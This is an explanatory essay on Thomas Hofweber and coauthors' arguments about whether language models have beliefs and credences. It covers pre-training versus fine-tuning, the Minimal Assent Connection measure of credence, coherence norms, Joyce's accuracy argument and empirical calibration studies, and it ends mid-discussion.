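# Thomas Hofweber on whether language models have beliefs and credences

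## Hofweber's question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text how text tends to continue, and can then write its own. If you ask a chatbot built on such a model for the capital of France, it will answer "Paris". Most people would say that the chatbot knows this, or at least believes it. Thomas Hofweber, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), has worked with three computer scientists on whether such statements are ever literally correct. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) answer that it depends on the model's training. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but that a model may have some if it is trained further for truthfulness, takes in the world through a camera, or learns from text its makers chose for being true.

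On their account, a belief is a state that has gone wrong if it is false. Nothing inside a pure text predictor goes wrong merely by being false, so it has no beliefs. They deliberately claim only that models of the other kinds "might well have beliefs", and leave open exactly what that would take.

### How Hofweber came to the question

Hofweber came to AI from other areas of philosophy. He went to the University of Munich to study chemistry and mathematics and took some philosophy classes on a whim, according to *Questioning AI*, a profile for UNC's research office (McIntyre, 2024). He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1999, under the logician Solomon Feferman and the philosopher John Perry, then spent four years at the University of Michigan before moving to UNC in 2003. In October 2022, his *Curriculum Vitæ* (Hofweber, 2022) listed his specialisms as metaphysics, the philosophy of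 language and the philosophy of mathematics; AI was not among them. His two books are on metaphysics. *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics* (2016) is about what we are really asking when we ask questions like "are there numbers?" or "are there properties?" *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023) defends the view that human minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it. On his website, Hofweber now describes himself as a professor of data science as well as philosophy, and lists language models as one of four current projects.

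In McIntyre's profile, Hofweber traces the move to his time at Stanford, where he worked with linguists and computer scientists on how symbols convey meaning by following rules. At UNC, his interest in how communication works and how language relates to the world led fairly naturally to comparing chatbots with people. He had been teaching a course called "AI and the Future of Humanity" since 2019. In spring 2023 he became the first director of the UNC AI Project, a research group based in the philosophy department that works with computer science, linguistics and the university's ethics centre. Its model was Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, which he had joined as a graduate student in the 1990s.

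Peter Hase, then a doctoral student, was one of the computer scientists who came to the group. He said in UNC's article on the launch, *Approaching artificial intelligence through an interdisciplinary lens*, that people in his field "sometimes use certain terminology loosely or misuse it". "Belief" may well be one such term, since engineers had for some years been publishing methods for changing what a model "believes" without much discussion of whether models have beliefs.

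The collaboration produced two papers in June 2024. *Are Language Models Rational?*, by Hofweber, Hase, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Hase's supervisor Mohit Bansal, is mostly philosophy and was revised in November 2025. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), which the four wrote with Xiang Zhou, is about model editing, the practice of altering a trained model so that it gives a new answer about some fact. It lists twelve open problems and reports an experiment that compares edited models with an ideal reasoner. Four of the problems concern the assumption that a language model has beliefs that can be edited. For instance, a model might have no single set of beliefs and instead express those of different speakers as the context changes.

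### How a language model learns

The answer turns on training, so the training needs a closer look. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to each token that might come next:

P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far and tₙ is a candidate for the next one. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" almost none. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

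The probabilities come from a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which are useless at the start of training. The training procedure shows the model a stretch of real text, compares the probabilities it assigns with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text brings the model's probabilities close to the pattern of the training data. A model that has been through only this stage is called a pre-trained model. The procedure never checks whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the data counts as much as a true one.

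Fine-tuning is any further training that comes afterwards. It may continue the same kind of training on a narrower body of text, such as questions with their answers or texts relevant to a particular application. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works differently. People rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates how well a person would rate any given output. They then adjust the original model's weights so that its outputs receive a higher reward.

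After RLHF, the numbers reflect what the raters liked as well as how text in the training data continues. Raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise, elegant or true, and Hofweber and his coauthors are interested in the last of these. Their flat "no" applies to models that haven't been fine-tuned. Few members of the public have ever talked to such a model, because ChatGPT and similar products are fine-tuned.

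### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is something that can be believed, for example that Paris is in France. The same proposition can be the content of a hope or a daydream, so a person can have it in mind without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues use "representational state" for any internal state that presents the world as being some way, truly or falsely. Beliefs are the representational states that are defective when false.

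People also believe things more or less strongly. A credence is the strength of a belief as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete certainty. Hofweber and colleagues warn against confusing a credence with a belief about a probability. Someone who believes with 99% credence that Paris is in France has a very firm belief about where Paris is, which is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France.

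A lottery shows the difference between credence, which is a state of the believer, and chance, which is a feature of the lottery, if there is any chance at all. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will win. Someone who has read the rules can be completely certain that ticket 12 has a 99% chance of losing, which is a credence of 1 in a proposition about a chance. The same person's credence that ticket 12 will lose is 0.99. Now suppose the draw has taken place in another room. The ticket has either won or lost, so it no longer has a 99% chance of losing, but the sensible credence that it lost is still 0.99 until the person learns the result.

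The risk of confusion is greater with language models because they already work with probabilities. The probability a model assigns to the token "Paris" measures how likely that token is to come next in a text. It attaches to a token, not a proposition, and does not appear to measure how strongly the model believes anything. A model that writes "there is a 99% chance that it will rain" is also not thereby revealing a credence, but at best expressing a belief about a chance. To get from token probabilities to credences, Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which involves asking the model whether something is so and comparing the probability that it assents with the probability that it dissents.

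All this talk of attaching numbers to propositions might seem to require that there are such things as propositions, and on that point Hofweber has for a long time held a minority view. He treats it at book length in *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics*. A shorter version is Hofweber (2016), in *From Remnants to Things, and Back Again*. In "Jane believes that Paris is in France", the words "that Paris is in France" look like the name of some object to which Jane stands in the relation of believing. Hofweber thinks they name nothing. They specify what Jane believes without referring to it. His main evidence is that the clause does not behave like a name. "Jane fears that Slovenia will win the World Cup" reports a worry about football, while "Jane fears the proposition that Slovenia will win the World Cup" reports a phobia of propositions. If both phrases simply picked out the same object,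 swapping them should not have changed what it takes for the sentence to be true. (With "believes" the swap is much less jarring, so the argument leans on the assumption that such clauses do the same job after both verbs.)

Hofweber holds that "everything" has two readings. In "Everything he eats is tasty", it makes a claim about a domain of objects, namely food. In "Everything he believes is true", which seems to be about a collection of propositions, a speaker can instead use it to endorse every instance at once: if he believes that snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and so on for anything else that could replace "snow is white". On this second reading, "there are propositions" is trivially true and implies nothing about what exists.

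Hofweber does not connect his view of propositions with language models. The 2024 paper on rationality cites none of his work on propositions, and his remarks about the philosophy of language in McIntyre's profile are general. His view does seem compatible with the paper, though. A statement of credence can be read as saying how strongly someone believes that Paris is in France, where the clause "that Paris is in France" specifies the belief without naming an object. A rule about the credences of all propositions can be read as endorsing each of its instances. The proposed measurement also gives the model a question in words, and everyone agrees that such questions exist. A reader who thinks propositions are real abstract objects can accept the same measurement, so the case about language models does not depend on Hofweber's metaphysics.

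### Rational, irrational and arational

The paper's title asks about rationality, and belief is relevant because rationality, in the sense that interests Hofweber and his coauthors, depends partly on what one believes. They call this the representational notion and distinguish it from the deflationary notion, often used in AI research, which calls a system rational as a term of approval if it does what it is supposed to do, by whatever means. On the representational notion, rationality depends on how the behaviour comes about. A person's action is rational in this sense when it arises in the proper way from internal states such as beliefs and desires, and those states can themselves be rational or not.

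A system could do very well on the first, deflationary notion without being a candidate for the second, representational one. In one of Hofweber and colleagues' examples, it might push matrices through a neural network without those matrices representing anything. This matters in practice because we predict what other people will do largely by working out what they believe and want. If someone thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry, we expect her to take an umbrella. If a model's intelligence does not come from states of that sort, this method would not work, and anyone trying to explain the model or keep it safe would need another. The question in the paper's title is close to trivial under the deflationary notion, so Hofweber and colleagues pursue the representational one and focus on beliefs, leaving desires and intentions aside.

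Among the norms that govern belief, they concentrate on coherence norms, which require that beliefs fit together. The simplest violation is a contradiction. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France must give up at least one of these beliefs, though the norm does not determine which. Coherence norms concern what a believer holds at a single time, so they raise fewer complications than norms about reasoning or responding to new evidence.

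Something can fail to be rational in this sense in two ways. A toaster is arational because the norms do not apply to it. If it burns the bread, it is a bad toaster but not an unreasonable one. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, since the norms do apply and the person falls short of them. This distinction matters when a chatbot contradicts itself. Calling the model irrational presupposes that it has beliefs and that they ought to cohere. If it has no beliefs, the contradiction is more like a toaster burning the bread. McIntyre's profile, which appeared four months before the paper, described language models as systems that should form contradictory beliefs because the internet text they learn from is contradictory. On the paper's account, however, a model that has learned only to predict such text has no beliefs at all.

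There are three questions to answer in order. Does a language model have internal states of the right kind, such as beliefs? If it does, do coherence norms apply to those states? And if they apply, does the model meet them? If the answer to either of the first two is no, the model is arational as far as coherence goes, meaning neither rational nor irrational, and the third question does not arise. *Are Language Models Rational?* is mainly about the first two questions, which Hofweber and colleagues think one can settle by argument for whole classes of models. The third is empirical, and its answer will vary from one model to the next. On the first question, Hofweber and colleagues begin by granting, for the sake of argument, that the internal states of language models represent the world at all, which many critics deny.

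## What makes an internal state a belief

A language model could be related to the fact that Paris is in France in three ways that are less demanding than believing it. The weakest is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite a strict definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske: a state carries the information that p if, given that state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Looser definitions require only that the state make p more probable. It takes a little more to be disposed to output the sentence "Paris is in France" when someone asks, though even a talking globe could have that disposition. It takes more again to represent Paris as being in France, since a representation can be true or false, whereas smoke can't be false even when it misleads people.

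Hofweber and colleagues use most of these notions without ranking them, and the ranking here is rough. For example, a talking doll is disposed to say "I'm hungry" but carries no information about hunger. Distinguishing the four still helps, because people who argue that models have beliefs often establish one of the weaker connections and then assume the strongest.

### From knowing to believing

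The easiest argument that language models have beliefs starts from knowledge. Almost any large model will correctly name the capital of France, so it seems to know the answer. Knowledge requires a true, well-supported belief, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. So the model has a belief about the capital of France.

Nearly everyone accepts that knowing something implies believing it, so Hofweber and colleagues question whether the model knows anything. A dictionary doesn't know what we learn from it. We can also tell from tracks in the snow which animals came by, and it would be even stranger to say that the snow knows this. People may likewise learn things by asking a model simply because it stores information.

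Unlike a dictionary, a model composes answers to questions that nobody has asked before. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever emphasise this ability. Cappelen and Dever argue that we are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and that we say quite literally that models answer ours. Since answering only makes sense as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, they conclude that we have reason to ascribe those to models too. But if answering requires beliefs, a sceptic who doubts that models have beliefs can also doubt that they answer questions, as opposed to producing text in which we find answers.

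### Truth as the standard

On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, a belief needs more than the right content. Suppose someone imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. The imagining is false, and there is nothing wrong with it. Someone who falsely believes the same thing has made a mistake, even if the belief brings extra confidence in the kitchen. One can put their argument about language models in four steps:

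1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that it is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pre-trained model is supposed to match the probabilities of the next token in its training data, and nothing else.
4. So its internal states are defective only if they make those probabilities worse, and none of them is a belief.

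The argument applies even to a model that builds a detailed internal picture of the world, such as Othello-GPT, which learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers could read off from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Altering that activity changed the moves the model predicted. Hofweber and colleagues can allow that such a state represents the board, but on their view its function is still only to help predict the data. A model trained on medieval astronomy would probably predict those texts best by representing the Sun as circling the Earth, and that representation would fulfil its function even though it is false.

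The last step is doubtful. Even if the model's overall task is to predict text, that may not set the standard for every state inside it. A heart helps an animal reproduce only indirectly, but a heart that fails to pump is defective in its own right. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that because representing the world is an efficient way to predict text about it, training can select for states that track the world.

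Human beliefs raise the same problem. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants. True beliefs mostly helped them do so, but some false ones may have helped too. If truth is still the standard for human beliefs, then a state can have that standard even when it is a means to something else. Hofweber and colleagues consider that true representations might help a model learn its data, but reply that a false one that helped just as much would not be flawed. They don't explain why this reply wouldn't apply equally well to human beliefs. They could say that people hold each other's beliefs to the truth by criticising and correcting them, whatever evolution selected those beliefs for. But the standard would then depend partly on how people treat a state, and people could hold a pre-trained model to the truth as well.

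### The premise about representation

All this assumes that a model's states represent the world, which Hofweber and colleagues accept without argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject this assumption. A model receives text as a series of numbers, one for each token, and the same kind of network could be processing amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. It is trained to predict more such numbers. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. They think fine-tuning is much the same, even with human feedback. If they are right, training for truthfulness could not produce beliefs about Paris, because the model would have no states about Paris for the training to change.

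One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections is that the word "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only when the word enters the network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how each layer then revises a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "bat" has a different vector after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that an implicit belief about a system would involve internal units that correspond to the system's parts and vary with those parts' properties. Othello-GPT seems to have such units for the squares of a board. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the same units would fit anything else with the structure of an Othello board. This worry about what determines the units' content is harder to dismiss.

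Granting that a model's states represent the world also creates a problem for the argument about truth. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. A common explanation of why the response to a bee is a mistake, and not a correct detection of "fly or bee", is that the state has the function of detecting flies and malfunctions when a bee sets it off. If a pre-trained model's states represent the world in this way, some of them are defective when they are false, which Hofweber and colleagues deny. They need a theory on which a state can represent the world without being supposed to get it right. Human imagining is like that, but people who imagine a restaurant also have perceptions and beliefs that can supply the content of what they imagine. A pre-trained model would have only the imaginings, and their content would have to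 come from somewhere else, perhaps from the people who wrote the text.

### Three routes to belief

If the standard comes from what a model is supposed to do, then giving the model a different task can change the standard. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways to make truth part of the standard.

The first is fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers, after which the internal states are there to serve truthfulness as well as prediction. The second is perception, since a camera could make a model's states responsive to what is in front of it, much as our beliefs respond to what we see. The third is choosing the training text for its truth. Training on true text has to be part of the model's purpose, so it isn't enough that the text happens to be true.

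Perception looks like the weakest of these on Hofweber and colleagues' own principles. Suppose a model learns to predict captions from photographs. Its states help it match the captions in its data, just as a text predictor's states help it match words, and adding pictures to the input doesn't by itself give the model a new task. Millière and Buckner describe a theory on which representation similarly depends on a learning history that selects for getting the world right, and a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient. Hofweber and colleagues say, however, that the connection has to be a proper one, so a model trained on images from comic books would not thereby perceive anything. Later in their paper they deny that even multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, have "perception as such".

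Fine-tuning matters more in practice, but raters can only reward what they think is true. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney." Hofweber and colleagues partly concede this, and compare it with the question of whether perception connects us to the world or only to how the world appears. The comparison is fair for honest mistakes, because children learn from parents who are sometimes wrong and still end up with beliefs.

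A more serious worry is that raters may also reward an answer because they like it. A confident or flattering falsehood can then score well even if no rater tried to identify the truth. Rewarding both truth and appeal need not rule out belief, since a state can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a cook's false belief may be useful because it makes the cook more confident. Still, part of the training must aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues' argument supports only the claim that human feedback *can* reward truthfulness, but in their conclusion they write as if models fine-tuned with RLHF were generally fine-tuned for truthfulness.

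Hase and colleagues are more careful in their paper on model editing, saying that nobody knows how far current training of this kind gives models beliefs of their own. They also mention evidence that RLHF can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated on some benchmarks, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are less reliably right about 80% of the time. One would not expect this if the training mainly brought the model's internal states closer to the truth. They leave open the possibility that a fine-tuned model may express its uncertainty in words instead. Rewards from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, don't depend on raters' opinions. They seem a better candidate for making truth the standard, but only for claims that a machine can check.

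### Two models with the same weights

Suppose two laboratories train models on the same text, with the same program and random starting point, and get exactly the same weights. One laboratory wanted a truthful model and chose the text because it was true. The other chose it because it was cheap, and it happened to be true. The two models are identical inside and assign the same probabilities after every prompt. Yet if truth by design counts and truth by accident does not, only the first model can have beliefs. The same could happen with fine-tuning, if a model trained only to predict text happened to end up with the same weights as a model rewarded for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues discuss neither case, but their distinction between design and accident comes close to committing them to this result.

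A defender can accept this. Whether something has a function often depends on its history, and a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. Donald Davidson similarly held that Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, would talk and act like the original but have no thoughts. But Hofweber and colleagues care about belief largely because it helps to explain and predict what a system does. Anyone predicting these two models' behaviour would do equally well by treating both as believers or neither, so if only one of them believes anything, belief makes no difference to behaviour.

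Another reply starts from Millière and Buckner's remark that designers' intentions may also give an artificial system its functions. Once the second laboratory offers its model to the public as a source of facts, that model is supposed to be truthful too. This removes the difference between the two models, but it makes beliefs very easy to acquire, since a pre-trained model could gain them through a change in its advertising.

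The defender might do better to say that whether a state is a belief depends on how it works now, for instance on whether the system revises it when it conflicts with the evidence. Training for truth would then be the usual cause of beliefs and good evidence for them, but not part of what a belief is. Both models would have beliefs or neither would. But one could then no longer rule out beliefs in pre-trained models by argument alone, without examining the models.

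### Belief without a history

Several established theories of belief treat the two models alike. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel holds that a person believes something if they have the right pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when thirsty, say so when asked, and be surprised to find it empty. The rival representationalist view is that a belief is a representation that plays the right causal role. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel adds that belief depends only on actual and possible behaviour and conscious experience, not on the underlying mechanism. Since it may be unclear whether an AI system has any experiences, he suggests saying that it has "belief*", a term that doesn't imply consciousness, and expects that people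 will end up just saying "belief".

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson think that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best explanation of what it does. Wilder, who writes a newsletter on what he calls "LLM psychology", applies a version of this view to models and recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* for the philosophical background. The system's behaviour must be predictable by treating it as a more or less rational agent, because if predictability alone were enough, a clock would have beliefs. Wilder and a doctoral student tested this on simple decision problems. If a model's belief sums up everything it knows about some unknown fact, then once we know the belief, learning its choice should give us no further information about that fact. Strong models nearly met this condition.

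The main difficulty for such views is that models can behave very differently after small changes to the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. Alternatively, a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the variation, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. They find the long plans of coding agents suggestive but note that the goals come from the user's prompt, and leave the question open.

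In practice, dispositional theories may often agree with Hofweber and colleagues. A pre-trained model will continue a geography textbook or a flat-earth pamphlet with equal ease, so its dispositions hardly amount to a view about the shape of the Earth. Fine-tuning makes its answers steadier. On a dispositional theory, however, any training that made them equally steady would be enough, even if nobody involved cared about truth. Hofweber and colleagues' account better explains why a false answer is a mistake and not just one more thing the model is disposed to say.

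### Whose beliefs they would be

Even if there is a belief somewhere, it might not be the model's own. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small model learned from 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions by a single author, with no labels showing who wrote which article.

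When the model then produced articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. The model's internal state halfway through an article predicted the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for A articles made the model produce A propositions 89% of the time. The model had learned what each type of author believes but had no consistent opinion of its own about which propositions were true. Andreas concludes that when a model learns from people who disagree, the only beliefs are those of the individual authors it models in a given context.

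This fits well with the claim that pre-trained models have no beliefs. It is harder to say whether fine-tuned models have any. Hase and colleagues note that RLHF encourages models to be truthful and avoid contradicting themselves, which goes beyond repeating the views of individual authors, but that the models' outputs are still much less coherent than what people say.

The beliefs might also be nobody's, if a model is like a database. A database doesn't aim to hold only true or consistent entries, and if two of them conflict, the people who maintain it are at fault. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend a related idea, that models are a technology for passing on what people have written, like a printing press. They then raise the problem that models seem able to introduce names for new things, such as the parts of a picture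 they have just made out of text characters, and no earlier writer could have supplied the reference. They respond that a model may have beliefs and intentions if ascribing them best explains what it does. Hase and colleagues doubt the comparison with a database for a different reason, which is that reinforcement learning gives a model a goal besides storing what its developers put in.

The choice affects how one interprets inconsistent answers. Suppose developers edit a model to say that the Space Needle is in London, but in another conversation it still says Seattle. Hase and colleagues point out that the editing method may be at fault, that the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or that it may still be modelling its training data rather than trying to be consistent. If the model simulates authors, the edit may have changed what one simulated author believes but not what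 the others believe.

Wilder asks whether the believer is the base model, the model together with its standing instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. The truth standard suggests one possible answer, because raters mostly reward the replies of a single character, the helpful assistant. Truth may therefore be the standard only for the states active when the model writes as that character. If a user asks for a story narrated by a flat-earther, the same weights will produce false sentences that are not mistakes.

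## How strongly a model believes, and whether its credences should cohere

Hofweber and colleagues base their measure of credence on asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probability that the next token is "yes". This works for any proposition that can be phrased as a question, and it needs only the probabilities that the model already computes.

### Building the definition

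The probability of "yes" is too low to be the credence, because a model can also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". The Minimal Assent Connection (MAC) therefore adds up the probabilities of all such replies. If AS is the set of assent sequences, the probability of assent is

as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every s in AS

This number is still too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree. A model that nearly always declined to discuss politics would seem to have almost no confidence in any political claim. So Hofweber and colleagues define ds(p) in the same way for dissents, such as "no" and "never", and take the credence to be assent's share of the two:

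cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For example, suppose a model assents to p with probability 0.56, dissents with probability 0.14, and gives some other reply the rest of the time. Its credence in p is 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. Asked about not-p, it assents with probability 0.28 and dissents with probability 0.42, so its credence in not-p is 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.20, though by the axioms of probability they should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. They think a rational believer would assent to not-p exactly as much as it dissents from p, but they don't include this in their definition of credence. If they did, no measurement could show that a model was incoherent.

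Nobody has a complete list of assents, so they suggest the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "yes" and "no". Its accuracy will vary from model to model. One source of error is that "No doubt about it" is an assent but begins with "no". The full sum can also count some replies twice if the list includes both "yes" and "yes, of course", because the probability of "yes" already covers every reply that begins with it.

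They leave out "I am sure that p" because, although it is clearly a way of agreeing, it also comments on the speaker's own confidence. They want to be able to check whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high, as one should. That check would be partly circular if such comments had helped to determine the credence.

### The accuracy argument

Why should 0.80 and 0.40 count as a failing? Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. If the goal is truth, then credences should be near 1 for true propositions and near 0 for false ones. The Brier score measures how far they miss. It takes the gap between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. If p is true, the model in the example scores (1 − 0.80)² + (0 − 0.40)² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Taking 0.10 off each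 credence makes them coherent and improves the score in either case:

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

We can tell that the second pair is better without knowing whether p is true. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative like this, which scores better whatever the facts are, whereas coherent credences have no such alternative.

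Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. Credences of 0.10 and 0.90 are coherent, but if p is true they score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair. The argument also depends on squaring the gaps. If we add them without squaring, both pairs in the table score 0.60 if p is true and 1.40 if it is false, so the coherent pair has no advantage. A common reason for squaring is that, with the plain sum, people would expect to score better by exaggerating. Someone who is 70% sure of p, for example, would expect a better score by moving to 100%.

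The argument holds only for something that aims at the truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply probabilism only to models with that aim, such as those fine-tuned for truthfulness. They treat logical consistency the same way. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so at least one is defective.

For a pre-trained model, coherence can conflict with predicting text accurately. People who write "Is it the case that the Moon landings were faked?" may mostly answer "yes", and so may people who ask whether the landings were real. A model that predicts both kinds of text correctly would then have a credence above 0.5 in each claim, and making it coherent would make its predictions worse. Hofweber and colleagues contrast such models with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

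### Doubts about the measurement

A month after the first version of the paper, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, went through the same three steps but rejected the formula at the end. Their first objection is that if "yes" counts because of what it means, then hedges such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" should count too, since they also express an attitude to p. A model might answer "probably not" with probability 0.92, "yes" with 0.07 and "no" with 0.01. If hedges count as neither assent nor dissent, its credence in p is 0.07/0.08, or about 0.88, although it nearly always says that p is probably false. The formula seems to be at fault here, though Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model's words fail to match its credence. Counting "probably not" as full dissent would ignore the hedge, and Keeling and Street see no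 obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

They also point out that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The MAC uses one wording, and it is unclear why that wording, rather than another, should reveal the credence. Fine-tuning may make this worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrase after RLHF than before.

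Another of their worries, that a model's credences depend on a setting called temperature, is easier to answer. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. If "yes" is four times as probable as "no" at a temperature of 1, the Yes-No approximation gives a credence of 0.80. At 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1 and the credence is 0.94. At 2, the ratio is 2 to 1 and the credence is 0.67. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a non-arbitrary choice.

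More fundamentally, they doubt whether any of these numbers tracks a state that helps explain what the model does, as a person's confidence does. They think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues use their formula to define a model's credences, so it can't be inaccurate as a thermometer can. But they also say that stronger beliefs are harder to give up in the face of new evidence, and their formula doesn't guarantee this. One could test it by measuring a model's credences, arguing against each proposition, and checking whether the model takes longer to give up those with higher credences.

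Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, came close to testing the Yes-No approximation directly. They took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether each label was right and, separately, whether it was not. For each question, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The two credences in a pair should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, more than the 0.20 in the invented example. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" on both questions.

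Hofweber and colleagues hold that such results count against the model's rationality if the model aims at truth. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the beliefs may instead be coherent and the method of measurement may distort them. Some evidence supports this. When Li and colleagues asked the same model to state its probabilities as numbers, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the model tended to accept both statements instead. It is hard to see how one set of beliefs could be incoherent in opposite directions, so at least one of the methods must be adding errors.

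They also tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer says it was trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev missed by only 0.064. This fits the idea that training for accurate probabilities leads to coherence, but the developer hasn't published enough about Jev to show that the training is responsible. Jev's credences in the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average.

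### Before and after fine-tuning

The formula gives a number for every language model, but Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs. On their account, pre-trained models have none, so for those models the ratio measures only how text tends to continue. Calculating it therefore can't help settle whether a model believes anything.

Awkwardly, the probabilities of pre-trained models are often the more informative ones. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) asked models the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. In pre-trained models, the share of the most common answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right. Their explanation is that if a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave an answer 70% of its probability,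 a simple adjustment would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such adjustments. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found something similar with multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it was correct, although Mistral's were an exception. Among models that reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly did not.

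Rewarding truth could have this effect. Suppose the evidence makes p 70% likely and raters reward correct answers. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while one that always says "yes" will be right 70% of the time. So the reward favours a MAC credence of 1, even though 0.70 has the better expected Brier score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The accuracy argument has a gap when applied to models, because it depends on training for accurate credences, which is different from training for true answers.

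Perhaps fine-tuned models express their confidence in words instead. Hase and colleagues describe a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*. The model could give that answer with 80% probability, or it could always give that answer and add "I am 80% sure". In the second case, a measure based only on the answer's probability would show complete certainty. But stated confidence isn't obviously a better measure, since Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly chose from a few high figures, which bore no relation to how often the models were right.

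Reasoning models raise a further problem, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer "yes" or "no". The next token after the question is therefore little guide to the answer, and by the end of the reasoning the model may have already settled on one. A natural extension of the MAC would be to run the model many times and count how often it assents rather than dissents. Müller and colleagues tried four methods on long answers, and the only well-calibrated one was similar to this. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning damaged calibration on their questions, so it is unclear how much the extension would help.

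### A model trained from scratch

When a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may still be modelling contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which without knowing how coherent the training text was, and nobody can check a large part of the internet for hidden contradictions. They recommend training a new model on text whose coherence the researchers control, and cite a 2024 experiment by Hase and colleagues.

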